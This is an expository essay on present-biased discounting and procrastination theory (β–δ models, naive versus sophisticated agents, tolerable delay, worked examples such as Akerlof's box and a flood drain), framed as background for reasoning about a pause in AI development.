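# Procrastination on Costly Precautions, and Its Application to an AI Pause

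## Present bias and the two kinds of agent

Present bias is the tendency to give more weight to what happens now than to what happens later, beyond what ordinary impatience would explain. Economists use it to explain why people put off things they themselves consider worth doing, such as quitting smoking or arranging a pension. It is particularly relevant to precautions, which usually require a sacrifice today and bring benefits later, if at all. A pause in the development of more capable AI systems would be a precaution of this kind on a very large scale.

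The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate present bias with an unpleasant job that takes seven hours if done on April 1 or eight hours if done on April 15. They write that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the job off and accept the extra hour. They base this on common experience and ran no experiment, though most readers will recognise the behaviour. People change their choice without having learned anything new, only because the work would now start today.

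### Why ordinary discounting never reverses

Economists usually model impatience with exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay multiplies a future cost or benefit by the same factor, δ (delta), which is at most 1. If the period is a day, a person choosing on February 1 between seven hours on April 1, 59 days away, and eight hours on April 15, 73 days away, compares 7 × δ^59 with 8 × δ^73. On April 1, the person compares 7 with 8 × δ^14. Dividing both February values by δ^59 gives the April values, so anyone who picks the seven hours in February picks them again in April.

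A sufficiently impatient person would prefer April 15, but would have had the same preference in February. This would also take extreme impatience, with δ below about 0.9905 a day. At that rate, a cost one year away carries roughly 3 percent of the weight of the same cost today. Crawford (2014), in *Now or Later?*, illustrates the general rule with "utils", or units of satisfaction. Anyone who discounts exponentially and prefers 10 utils now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 utils in 25 weeks to 15 in 26.

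People's answers to questions about money do not fit that rule well. Crawford reports a 1981 study in which Richard Thaler asked what later sum would be as good as $15 today. The typical answer was $20 after one month and $100 after ten years. The one-month answer implies a discount rate of 345 percent a year and the ten-year answer implies about 19 percent, so no single δ fits both.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already worked out what follows when the discount rate is not constant. He distinguished two reasons for caring about a glass of champagne next September 26. The date might be his birthday, which matters equally however far away it is, or it might matter because of its distance, so that its weight changes as it approaches. Strotz proved that when weights depend on distance, a person will stick to earlier plans only if the discount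 rate is the same at every distance. Otherwise, the person will generally abandon the plan that seems best today, even if every forecast in it comes true. Strotz called the everyday version, in which people keep putting off an unpleasant task until tomorrow, the "mañana effect".

### The β–δ formula

The model that most economists now use adds one number to exponential discounting:

U = u(now) + β × [δ × u(1 period ahead) + δ² × u(2 periods ahead) + δ³ × u(3 periods ahead) + …]

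Here u is the satisfaction or discomfort felt in a given period, and U is the value the person places today on the whole stream. The new number, β (beta), is at most 1 and reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion relative to the present. When β = 1, the formula is ordinary discounting again. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), drew the curve for β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives weights of 1 for now, then 0.594, 0.588, 0.582 and so on. The weight falls by 41 percent in the first period and by 1 percent in each period after that.

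That is enough to produce the April reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe their example in words, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let each hour of work count as one unit of unpleasantness, let β be 0.8, and set δ to 1, since two weeks is too short for ordinary discounting to matter much. On February 1 both dates lie in the future, so the seven hours count as 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and the eight hours as 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and the person prefers the seven. On April 1 the seven hours count in full, as 7, while the eight hours still count as 6.4, so the person waits. Any β below 7/8 gives the same switch, while a person with a β of 0.9 would do the work on April 1.

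The formula comes from work on saving across generations. In Phelps and Pollak (1968), *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, each period is a generation that decides how much to save for those who come after. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, quote their definition of "perfect altruism": a generation weighs its own consumption against its successor's exactly as it weighs any later generation's against the one after that. In the notation above, that is β = 1. A generation with a lower β favours itself over all its descendants, yet wants each of them to be more generous to the next than it is. Fels and Zeckhauser also show that if each generation cares about its successors' whole well-being, including the pleasure they take in their own descendants' welfare, the same formula follows and β cannot equal 1.

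Arrow's *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) revived this reading for climate policy. In it, generations accept a duty to treat everyone equally but do not feel bound to sacrifice themselves completely to that duty. Laibson had already applied the formula to a single person, first in his 1994 doctoral thesis. He called it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it approximates a smoother, hyperbolic curve that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people. The formula is much easier to do algebra with than that curve.

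The formula is convenient, but it treats "now" differently from all later times without specifying how long "now" lasts. Crawford suggests a β of about 2/3 when the period is a day. The same β with a period of a year would describe much more persistent delay, so a value of β means little without the length of the period.

### Selves, and what they expect of each other

If preferences change with the date, a person has no single set of preferences to act on. Economists therefore treat the person in each period as a separate decision-maker, a "self", who controls only that period's action. Monday's self can predict whether Tuesday's self will go running but cannot make it do so. Strotz compared these selves to a family of brothers. The eldest divides up the yearly income of an estate, knowing that he will die within the year and that the next brother will then divide it as he prefers. The eldest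 can lock the money into a trust, or he can be extra generous to his favourites while he still has the power.

What today's self does therefore depends on what it expects of tomorrow's, and here the theory distinguishes between agents:

- A *time-consistent agent* has β = 1. This agent's plans do not change merely because time passes, though new information can still change them.
- A *naive agent* has β below 1 and wrongly expects to be time-consistent from the next period on.
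- A *sophisticated agent* also has β below 1, and correctly predicts being just as present-biased in future.

Naive and sophisticated agents with the same β want the same things today and differ only in their forecasts. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) represent the forecast as a separate number, the β that a person expects to have later. It is 1 for a naive agent and equals the true β for a sophisticated one. It lies in between for a partly naive agent, who expects to be present-biased but underestimates how much. Real people seem to be partly naive and partly sophisticated. They join Christmas savings clubs that lock their money away, which makes sense only for someone who distrusts their future self, but they also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to stop smoking tomorrow.

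An example from O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper shows how much the forecast matters. A film lover must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that evening's film. The films get better each week, so the utility lost by missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The report is worth the same whenever it is written, δ is 1, and β is ½ for the two present-biased agents.

The time-consistent agent writes the report on the first Saturday and misses a film worth 3. The naive agent compares losing 3 now with half of next week's 5, which is 2.5, and goes to the cinema, fully intending to write next Saturday. The comparison is then 5 against 4 on the second Saturday and 8 against 6.5 on the third, so the naive agent keeps waiting, writes on the last Saturday and misses the best film, worth 13. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. This agent would wait on the third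 Saturday, so waiting on the second would mean missing the film worth 13. On the second Saturday that loss counts as 6.5, which is worse than losing 5 at once, so the agent will write the report then. Knowing this, the sophisticated agent goes to the cinema on the first Saturday and delays the report by one week.

### Immediate costs and immediate rewards

Writing the report, going to the doctor and mowing the lawn are *immediate-cost tasks*, because the cost falls in the period when the agent does the task and the benefit comes afterwards. With an immediate-reward task, the pleasure comes at once and any cost follows, so present bias leads people to act too early, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call "preproperation".

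O'Donoghue and Rabin show the effect with the same four films. This time the film lover has one free ticket and no money for another. The time-consistent agent waits for the best film. The naive agent plans to wait too, but gives in and uses the ticket on the third Saturday. The sophisticated agent does worst and uses the ticket on the first, mediocre film. This agent foresees giving in on the third Saturday, so sees no point in waiting on the second, and then none in waiting on the first. Foresight therefore does not always correct present bias. They prove that for a single task with an immediate cost, foresight never leaves the agent worse off than naivety would, but the proof does not extend to tasks that must be done repeatedly.

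### What counts as procrastination

Whether a delay is harmful depends on the standard used to judge it. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the *long-run view*, which is how the agent would rank the options with β set to 1. They imagine a period before the first in which the agent has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods evenly. *Procrastination* means waiting when acting is better by the long-run view.

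Crawford's slides give an example in which exercise lowers utility by 6 on the day it is done and raises it by 8 later, with β = ½ and δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½(8) = −2, so the person doesn't do it. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½(8 − 6) = +1, so the person sincerely plans to do it then. When tomorrow comes, exercising that day is again worth −2, and the person puts it off again. This delay is procrastination because, in the long-run view, exercise is worth +2 on either day.

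In a stricter sense, procrastination means never doing a task that even the present-biased agent would rather do today than never. The sofa case doesn't qualify, because the person values exercising today (−2) less than never exercising (0). With an illustrative later benefit of 14, exercising today is worth +1, so the person prefers it to never exercising. But exercising tomorrow is worth +4, and a naive agent can keep putting it off indefinitely.

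Economists disagree about whether a person's long-run view should override their present one. Strotz doubted that anything could settle the matter, since he saw a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" with no neutral judge among them. Crawford describes a study in which recovering heroin addicts who had just taken a dose of a craving-reducing drug would pay $50 for an extra dose that day but only $35 for one five days later. He says most behavioural economists would take $35 as the truer value, while a libertarian minority objects to overruling the present self. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit the difficulty, but defend the long-run view on the grounds that a stricter test, which counts an option as better only if no self objects, often fails to rank two options when all but one of the selves agree. In the April example, every self from February 1 to March 31 wants the work done on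 April 1, and only the self who would have to do it objects. That seems a fair reason to side with the majority, at least where the dissenting self gains little and the others lose a lot.

The definition also distinguishes procrastination from plain impatience. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver 2024) uses a time-consistent agent with the same δ as the benchmark. Arrow's figures show how much δ alone can reduce the value of a distant benefit. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a benefit fifty years away keeps 61 percent of its value. At 4 percent it keeps 14 percent, and at 10 percent it keeps less than 1 percent. The United States government officially used the 10 percent rate for public investments for twenty years. A government that discounts at that rate will turn down most measures against climate change, perhaps wrongly. It isn't procrastinating, though, because it turns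 them down every year and doesn't plan to adopt them later, whereas a procrastinator keeps planning to start.

It is also not procrastination to decline a task that is not worth its cost. If exercise cost 6 and brought a benefit of only 5, skipping it would be the right choice even on the long-run view. An observer can find it hard to tell such a choice from procrastination. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention someone who grows fat on potato chips, either through poor self-control or because the chips are worth it to that person. Only the first is a mistake, but the behaviour is the same in both cases, so inaction alone does not show whether someone is present-biased.

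A pause in AI development would temporarily stop work on more capable systems, while people could keep using the ones they have. It appears to be an immediate-cost task, though that classification needs its own argument. The pause would give up economic growth from the start, and the intended reduction in the risk of catastrophe would come only later.

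## Why a naive agent may never act

While the economist George Akerlof was living in India, he had to send a box of clothes to the United States for his friend Joseph Stiglitz, who had left it behind after a visit. Akerlof expected the errand to take a whole working day because of Indian bureaucracy and what he called his own ineptitude. According to Surowiecki's *Procrastination and the limits of rational thinking*, Akerlof decided each morning for more than eight months that "the next morning would be the day to send the Stiglitz box". The box finally went with another friend's shipment to the United States, shortly before Akerlof went home.

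### Akerlof's model

Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, turned the episode into a small model. He argued that people give too much weight to whatever is vivid, or "salient", and that the trouble of an errand is more vivid on the day itself than a few days ahead. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) restates the model with slight changes. Posting the box has a one-time cost c, whichever day the agent does it, and each day Stiglitz goes without his clothes costs x. The agent multiplies the cost of posting today by a factor b, greater than 1, but weighs later costs correctly.

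Posting today then feels like a cost of b × c, while posting tomorrow feels like a cost of c + x. The agent waits whenever

(b − 1) × c > x

Nothing in this comparison depends on the date, so an agent who waits today will find the same reason to wait tomorrow.

The bias can be very small. Suppose a day's work is worth $100 and Stiglitz's use of the clothes is worth $1 a day. The best plan is to post the box at once, at a cost of $100. An agent who overweights today's costs by 2 percent waits, because posting today seems to cost $102 and waiting until tomorrow only $101, including the lost day of use. If a free shipment leaves after a year, posting stops being worthwhile once fewer than 100 days remain, because the clothes would then give less than $100 of use. The agent spends about 265 days intending to post the box the next morning and then gives up. Stiglitz loses $365 worth of use, and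 the agent saves only $100 of work. Each day's delay costs at most $1, which illustrates Akerlof's point that people who come close to the best choice every time can still do badly overall.

Akerlof planned every morning to post the box the next day. A sensible decision to hold out for a free shipment would explain why he didn't post it, but not why he kept planning to.

Kleinberg and Oren show that the model is a case of the β–δ formula, with a naive agent, δ equal to 1 and b equal to 1/β. Overweighting today by 2 percent corresponds to a β of about 0.98. O'Donoghue and Rabin read Akerlof as treating the extra weight as a kind of illusion, in which today's costs look larger than they are by the person's own true preferences. Akerlof did not describe it as a change in preferences. If the extra weight is an illusion, the long-run view should almost certainly prevail, because the present self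 misjudges the size of the cost.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive film lover, who puts off a report until the last of four Saturdays, follows the same pattern, except that each delay brings a larger loss than the one before. On the long-run view, the three losses are 2, 3 and 5. On the first Saturday, the agent would rather have written the report that day than on the last Saturday, because missing the last film, even at half weight, is more than twice as bad as missing the first. But the agent never compares those two dates, because each delay comes with a plan to write the report the following week. The agent finally writes it only because it is due, and many precautions have no due date.

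### A task with no deadline

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin remove the due date. An agent can do a task in any period or never do it. Doing it costs c in that period and brings a benefit of v in every later period, forever. Many precautions look roughly like this. A homeowner who installs a storm drain has one season of expense and mud, then less flood damage every year.

Seen from today, acting now is worth

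−c + β × (δv + δ²v + δ³v + …)

The series in brackets adds up to δv/(1 − δ), so the value of acting now is −c + βδv/(1 − δ). Never acting is worth zero. Acting now therefore beats never acting when

v/c ≥ (1 − δ)/(βδ)

O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a task "β-worthwhile", meaning that even the present-biased agent would rather do it today than never do it.

A naive agent, however, is not choosing between today and never. This agent expects to be time-consistent from the next period on, and a time-consistent agent does the task immediately whenever v/c is at least (1 − δ)/δ. Any task that is worthwhile for the present-biased agent passes that easier test. The naive agent concludes that waiting means doing the task next period, which from today is worth

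βδ × (−c + δv/(1 − δ))

The difference between the two options comes down to two amounts. Waiting shrinks the felt cost from c to βδc, a saving of (1 − βδ)c. It also gives up one period's benefit, which counts today as βδv. The agent acts now only if the benefit given up is at least as large as the saving, that is, if

v/c ≥ (1 − βδ)/(βδ)

When β is below 1, this bound is always higher than the one for preferring to act today over never acting. If v/c falls between the two bounds, the agent would rather act today than never, but would rather act next period than today. It faces the same choice next period, so it keeps putting the task off and never acts.

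Suppose builders can put in the drain only in the dry season, so the householder decides once a year. As an illustration, let β = 0.9 and δ = 0.97 a year, which puts the lower bound at about 0.034 and the upper bound at about 0.145. If the drain costs 100 units of money and trouble and saves 10 a year, v/c is 0.10, which lies between them. The householder values acting this year at 191 and acting next year at 195, so they plan to act next year. The same comparison recurs every year, so they never put in the drain, and they lose something worth 191 to them for the sake of an apparent gain of 4.

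That householder isn't especially impatient. A time-consistent person with the same δ would put in the drain at once for any saving above about 3 a year. More patience wouldn't help either. With δ at 0.999, the drain's future savings, before the mark-down for present bias, come to 9,990 against a cost of 100. The householder still waits, because waiting saves about 10.1 in felt cost and gives up a benefit that counts as about 9.0. Even with δ at 1, the upper bound is (1 − β)/β, or 0.111, and the drain's 0.10 is below that. This limit matches Akerlof's condition, since (1 − β)/β equals b − 1.

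Whether a task is worth doing depends on the sum of its future benefits, but whether a naive agent does it depends on how the cost compares with the benefit of a single period. A naive agent may therefore never take a precaution whose total benefits are a hundred times its cost, if those benefits come slowly enough. For a single task, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that raising either the agent's patience or the benefit in each period never makes a naive agent more likely to delay. In the example, though, only raising the benefit would get the drain built. If it saved 20 a year instead of 10, the householder would build it this season.

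Ordinary impatience does not produce this behaviour. If costs and benefits stay the same, a time-consistent agent either does the task in the first period or decides never to do it. Time-consistent people can put work off in more elaborate models, such as those that let them divide a long task into parts. But Fischer reports in *Read This Paper Even Later* that her fully rational model of this kind produces serious procrastination only if people are extremely impatient or extremely willing to shift effort between dates.

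### Shorter periods, longer delays

Suppose the householder can hire builders every month, instead of deciding only once a year, and the 10 percent mark-down for the future begins after a month instead of a year. If we adjust δ to keep a year's ordinary discounting the same, the upper bound becomes about 0.114 a month. The householder would then build a drain that costs 100 only if it saved at least about 11.4 a month, or 137 a year. With yearly decisions, saving 14.5 a year was enough.

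The same calculation for shorter periods gives these figures, all for a task that costs 100, with β = 0.9 and a yearly δ of 0.97:

| The agent can act every | Benefit per year that makes acting now better than never | Benefit per year at which the naive agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| year | 3.4 | 14.5 |
| month | 3.4 | 137 |
| week | 3.4 | 581 |
| day | 3.4 | about 4,060 |

The middle column hardly moves because the length of the period has almost no effect on whether the drain is worth having. The last column rises steeply because waiting a day makes the cost feel a tenth smaller, just as waiting a year does, but the householder loses only a day of the drain's benefit. A naive agent with a β of 0.9 does a task only if it repays its cost within about seven to nine periods, which is seven years if the period is a year but only nine days if it is a day.

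In *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, Hyndman and Bisin (2021) model an agent who can act at any moment. The "present" lasts for a random length of time, which they let shrink towards zero. The cost of the task also varies at random, so it is sometimes low. They prove that a naive agent still never does the task unless the cost falls to exactly zero. Let V be the reward, already adjusted for ordinary discounting, and x the current cost. Acting now is worth βV − x. The agent believes that a time-consistent self could do the task an instant later at practically the same cost, which is worth at least β(V − x). The second value is larger whenever x is above zero, however large the reward is.

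The table keeps β at 0.9 while the period shrinks, which assumes that the special weight of the present wears off after a month, a week or a day. If it lasts a year, postponing the drain by a month leaves the expense inside the "present" and gains almost nothing, so monthly decisions would do little harm. The formula uses one period for both how often someone can act and how long their "now" lasts, but the two can differ. The table therefore doesn't show that a person can cure procrastination just by reviewing decisions less often, or that every extra meeting makes it worse.

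The length of the period also affects how to read estimates of β. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) imagine monthly data produced by thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias. An economist who fits a model with monthly periods to those data will find very large impatience. That estimate would poorly predict how the person who made the decisions chooses between something now and something a month from now.

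### How much a slight bias can cost

A slight present bias does only slight harm in any single decision, as long as costs are limited. If no cost can exceed X, a present-biased agent who puts a task off to a particular later date and does it then loses at most (1 − β)/β times X on the long-run view. With X at 100, that is about 11 for a β of 0.9 and about 1 for a β of 0.99.

Naive agents do not act on the date they planned, and their losses can accumulate. In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a task that the agent must do once within a fixed number of periods, with both the cost and the reward between zero and X. The best possible result is a reward of X at almost no cost, and the worst is a cost of X with no reward, so no one can lose more than 2X. They prove that for any β below 1, however close to 1, there are tasks on which a naive agent's loss is arbitrarily close to 2X.

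Their proof constructs such a task, illustrated here with X = 100 and β = 0.9. In the first period the task costs 1 and brings a reward of 100, so a time-consistent agent does it and gains 99. The cost then rises by 11 percent each period. The naive agent discounts next period's cost by 10 percent, which makes it look slightly lower than today's, so the agent waits. After about 45 periods the cost reaches its ceiling of 100, and the reward starts to fall by 11 a period. The agent still waits, because discounting cuts the cost from 100 to 90, a saving of 10, while the lost reward of 11 counts as only 9.9. About ten periods later the reward is gone and the deadline arrives, so the agent bears the cost of 100 for no reward and ends up 199 worse off than the time-consistent agent.

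With a β of 0.99, the cost has to rise by 1 percent a period and the reward has to fall by 1 unit, so the agent needs about 560 periods to reach the same loss of 199. A weaker bias does not reduce the worst possible loss, but the agent must make more small mistakes to reach it.

This result describes the worst case, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking it too literally. The task in the proof gets worse at just the rate the agent will tolerate. If the cost were about to jump by 20 percent, an agent with a β of 0.9 would act at once, because the later cost would look higher than the cost of acting now, even after the mark-down. Naive agents can therefore respond well to a sudden deterioration but badly to a gradual one, which matters for any danger that grows over time.

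Naive planning also seems to go badly wrong only when the agent repeatedly postpones. Kleinberg and Oren represent a project as a network of links, each with a cost, that an agent follows from a starting point to a goal. At every junction the agent picks the route with the lowest apparent cost, counting the next link in full and discounting all later ones. Kleinberg and Oren prove that, roughly speaking, if such an agent's total cost is very many times the lowest possible, the network must contain a large copy of Akerlof's box problem. Other kinds of bad planning can also waste effort, but not on that scale.

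Without a deadline, nothing forces the agent to pay for a worthless result, and the loss is the benefits the agent never receives. On the long-run view, the householder with a δ of 0.97 loses 223, a little over twice the cost of the drain. With a δ of 0.999, the loss is 9,890, or about 99 times the cost. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that this multiple has no upper limit, even for an agent who is only partly naive.

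These losses are also unusually hard to dispute, because when a task passes the lower bound and the agent never does it, every self is worse off than if the first self had done it. The self in the first year valued acting at 191, so it would rather have put in the drain that year than never have it. Every later self would have had the benefit of the drain without any of the mud. Some economists object to judging people by their long-run view because it favors some of a person's selves over others, but that objection does not apply here. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore count endless delay of a worthwhile task as a mistake even by the stricter test that no self may object to the alternative.

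### What endless delay requires

The householder waits forever because every year looks exactly like the last. In the example, waiting seems better by only 4 units on a cost of 100, so a small change would end the delay. The householder would accept a 4 percent discount this year if they expected the full price to return next year. A permanent price cut would have to be much deeper, to below 69, because next year's drain would be cheaper too. An unusually wet forecast would also end the delay if it raised the coming year's expected damage from 10 to about 15. In real life, prices, weather and circumstances vary, and many people who keep putting something off eventually act.

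A temporary drop in cost gets a naive agent to act only if waiting means losing it, so its effect again depends on the length of the period. The householder takes the discount because it will be gone next year. Hyndman and Bisin's agent, who can act at any moment, puts off acting even when the cost is very low, because the cost will still be low an instant later.

A deadline also limits delay, but it doesn't necessarily help. Hyndman and Bisin find that, in the same limiting case, a naive agent with a deadline waits until the last moment and then does the task only if the cost is not too high. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that endless delay is an artefact of their simple model, and mention external deadlines as an obvious force that would limit it.

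A more serious objection is that people learn. Someone who has planned every morning for two hundred days to post a box, and has failed each time, has excellent evidence that they won't post it tomorrow either. On this view, a naive agent should gradually become sophisticated, and a model that assumes the agent stays naive forever describes only the first few rounds.

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin agree that after many broken plans a person may see that planning is futile and simply do the task now. But they suspect that such learning is slow and does not carry over from one situation to another. In the 1999 paper they note that people know they are usually too optimistic about when they will finish a project, and are still too optimistic about the current one. A person can therefore know their own weakness in general and still underestimate it in each new task, which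 is all the model requires.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also point out that this kind of learning is harder to model than it sounds. Each self acts only once, so today's self would have to infer how tomorrow's self will behave from what yesterday's self did. That inference makes sense only if people do not already know how present-biased they are. They think people do make such inferences, but say economists have yet to work out the logic.

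Their reply rests mostly on common observation. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin write that people seem to predict hundreds of times that tomorrow they will start a diet, give up smoking or write a referee's report. Neither a time-consistent agent nor a fully sophisticated one would be wrong about this so often. Akerlof's eight-month delay with the box is striking because he was an economist with a professional interest in decisions, but it is a single anecdote, told from memory.

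The reply is most convincing for tasks that a person faces only once. A student who leaves every essay until the last night gets a clear result each time and can do better on the next one. A householder deciding on a single large precaution, such as flood protection, can learn only from past postponements, and each of them can have a different excuse, such as busy builders, a shortage of money or a wedding that summer. The householder may not notice the pattern until after a flood, when it is too late to act on it.

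## How a sophisticated agent limits the delay

A householder who noticed the pattern would ask whether they will really put in the drain next year, rather than whether next year is a better time to do it. From the start, a sophisticated agent judges waiting by what its later selves will actually do.

### Working back from the last date

The agent predicts what its later selves will do by working backwards from the last possible date. By this reasoning, the sophisticated film lover in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, with a β of ½, writes the report on the second of the four Saturdays. The full plan is wait, write, wait, write. The report is already finished by the last two Saturdays, but the plan for them still matters, since the film lover writes on the second Saturday only because they know they would wait on the third.

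Plans of this kind can depend on arbitrary details. Sarver gives an example in which the cost rises by half each period and β is again ½. Waiting one period always looks better than acting now, and waiting two always looks worse, so the plan alternates between acting and waiting, counting back from the deadline. If the number of periods is even, the agent acts in the second period, and if it is odd, in the first. Sarver finds this a bit strange, and it is hard to believe that anyone starts a job today because the deadline is 101 days away and not 100. He suggests that this happens partly because the deadline is fixed and the costs are fully known. In a later model with uncertainty and no deadline, the agent follows a steadier rule and acts whenever conditions pass a threshold.

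### Tolerable delay

The drain has no deadline, so we cannot work backward from a last date. Even so, a sophisticated householder cannot put it off forever. If they foresaw that they would never build it, their choice this year would be between building now, which they value at 191, and never building, which they value at zero. They would build now, so the forecast would be wrong. The same argument applies to any task the agent would rather do now than never.

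How long the agent can wait depends on what O'Donoghue and Rabin call the maximum tolerable delay, the longest wait that the agent prefers to acting now. Building d years from now is worth

βδ^d × (δv/(1 − δ) − c)

to the householder today. With β = 0.9, δ = 0.97, a cost of 100 and a saving of 10 a year, this comes to 195 for a wait of one year and 189 for a wait of two. Since building now is worth 191, the householder would rather build next year than now, but would rather build now than in two years. The tolerable delay is one year.

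A sophisticated householder builds only in a year when waiting would mean a longer delay than they can tolerate. Here they can tolerate a delay of one year but not two, so they must plan to build every second year if the drain is not yet there. If the building years are 1, 3, 5 and so on, they build immediately, because skipping this year would mean waiting until year 3. If the building years are 2, 4, 6 and so on, they skip the first year, knowing that they will build in the second. Under either plan the drain is in by the second year, whereas the naive householder never builds it. If they could tolerate a delay of two years, they would plan to build every third year, and there would be three possible plans.

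More frequent decisions harm a sophisticated agent much less than a naive one. If the householder could hire builders in any month, and the 10 percent mark-down applied after a month, the tolerable delay would be 19 months. With daily decisions, it would be just under 600 days. The wait is limited by the benefit lost over the whole delay rather than over a single period, and that loss depends on how much time passes.

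The argument requires the householder to keep to one forecast as well as know their own β. Sarver points out that a householder who could switch between the two plans, expecting in every odd year to build in the even years and in every even year to build in the odd ones, would always expect to build next year and never do so. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by assuming that the forecast for a given year is the same whenever the householder makes it. That is reasonable for someone who really knows themselves, but the argument depends heavily on it.

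Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, finds the alternating plans perhaps unconvincing and suggests that the agent behaves the same way in every period. In his example, doing a task lowers utility by 1 immediately and raises it by 5 a period later, with β = ½ and δ = 0.8. Acting now is worth 1, waiting one period is worth 1.2 and waiting two is worth 0.96. If the agent expects each later self to act with a probability of one half, waiting is also worth 1, so the agent is willing to do either. Asheim interprets the probability as the agent's uncertainty about its own future behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to choose at random.

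His method gives a 59 percent chance of building the drain in any given year. The delay then has no firm limit, but it averages about eight months, and the chance of still having no drain after five years is about 1 percent. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention this kind of solution in a footnote and say that it causes no severe loss.

### What the remaining delay costs

On the long-run view, building in the second year instead of the first costs the householder 6.7, while never building costs the naive householder 223. The gap reflects a general result in O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper, that a slight bias does only slight harm to a sophisticated agent. Such an agent knows when it will act if it doesn't act now, so it chooses its whole delay in a single decision. Its total loss from delaying therefore can't exceed the limit on the loss from one postponement, which is about 11 for the drain.

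Foresight also leads the agent to act early only when acting early is a good idea. An agent that acts now to prevent a later delay still gives too much weight to today's cost, so if acting looks worthwhile to it, acting looks even better on the long-run view.

### Never later, and sometimes too early

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for a task done once, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive agent with the same β. The naive agent acts today only if it prefers today to every later date, because it believes it can choose any of them. The sophisticated agent only has to prefer today to the date on which it would actually act if it waited. So the sophisticated agent is ready to act whenever the naive agent is.

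A sophisticated agent may even act before a time-consistent one. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, missing that evening's sports event to do so. The paper is worth 12 if the student writes it on Friday and 18 on Saturday or Sunday, when there is more time. The events are worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively, and β is ½.

| Day | Value of paper | Event missed | Long-run value |
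|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Saturday | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Sunday | 18 | 13 | 5 |

The time-consistent student writes the paper on Saturday. The naive student plans to do the same, but on Saturday finds that writing now is worth 9 − 8 = 1 and writing on Sunday is worth half of 5, or 2.5, and so puts it off. The sophisticated student predicts this on Friday, and so compares writing now, worth 6 − 3 = 3, with writing on Sunday, worth 2.5. The sophisticated student therefore writes on Friday and hands in a worse paper than a weekend's work would have produced. This is an overreaction, but on the long-run view it loses only 1, while the naive student's delay loses 5.

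An observer could therefore see a sophisticated agent rush into a precaution and wrongly conclude that it has no present bias. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, shows how to tell the two kinds of agent apart by adding a date that the agent then doesn't use. He proves that only a sophisticated agent can respond by acting earlier, and only a naive agent by acting later. If the weekend paper were due on Saturday night, the sophisticated student would write it on Saturday. Allowing Sunday as well makes the student write it on Friday, even though Sunday goes unused. If only Friday and Sunday were possible, the naive student would write on Friday. Adding Saturday leads the naive student to wait for Saturday, skip it and write on Sunday.

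The one laboratory test of whether sophisticated people act sooner than naive ones found the reverse. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, asked students to stuff envelopes on one of three Tuesdays, for a fixed £8 paid after the last Tuesday. The job grew from 20 letters on the first Tuesday to 35 on the second and 60 on the third. They estimated each student's β from choices between sums of money, and counted present-biased students as sophisticated if they described themselves as people who delay things. The 31 sophisticated students did the job significantly later than the 18 naive ones.

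The groups were small, and the experiment was a weak test of the theory. If the unpleasantness of the job is proportional to the number of letters, a student delays from the first Tuesday to the second only if their β is below 20/35, or about 0.57. If the trip to the laboratory was also unpleasant, a milder bias would be enough. But Cerrone and Lades classed everyone with a β below 0.95 as present-biased, so the model may predict that many of these students would go on the first Tuesday whether they were naive or not. Their question about delaying things also seems likely to pick out habitual procrastinators. The students who admitted to delaying things also reported more past procrastination, and Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit made them late again. The result is a warning that people who know they procrastinate don't necessarily do anything about it, but it is weak evidence about whether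 foresight would help someone who used it.

### Where foresight fails

The ordering holds for a task done once, but O'Donoghue and Rabin note that foresight can make delay worse when an agent must do something several times. Suppose the film lover has two reports to write and three Saturdays left, can write only one report each Saturday, and the films are now worth 5, 8 and 13.

The naive agent writes one report immediately, expecting to write the other next week, but then puts the second off until the last Saturday and misses films worth 18 in total. The sophisticated agent knows that if it writes one report now, next week's self will put off the other. Today, it values the films missed under that plan at 5 + 6.5 = 11.5. The only way to force next week's self to write a report is to write none now, leaving two reports for two Saturdays. The agent values the films missed under this plan at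 4 + 6.5 = 10.5, so it goes to the cinema. It ends up missing films worth 21, which is worse than the naive agent's 18 and much worse than the time-consistent agent's 13.

Fischer finds a different weakness when people can spread work over many days. Her agent has ten weeks to complete a job that needs an average of four hours a day. β is 2/3, δ is 1, and each extra hour of leisure in a day is worth less than the one before. The reward is fixed and comes at the end. On the first day, the agent would like to take the day off and then work about four hours every day. But it knows that tomorrow's self will also want a day off, and that later selves will use part of any work done now to take more leisure, which makes working today less attractive.

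Under Fischer's formula and numbers, the agent does nothing for the first five weeks, then works a little more each day. About 40 percent of the 280 hours fall in the last week, with more than 20 hours on the final day. The agent correctly predicts its own behavior throughout. With a one-off task, a sophisticated agent can say "if I don't do it now, it won't happen for two years", but here no single idle day has such a clear consequence.

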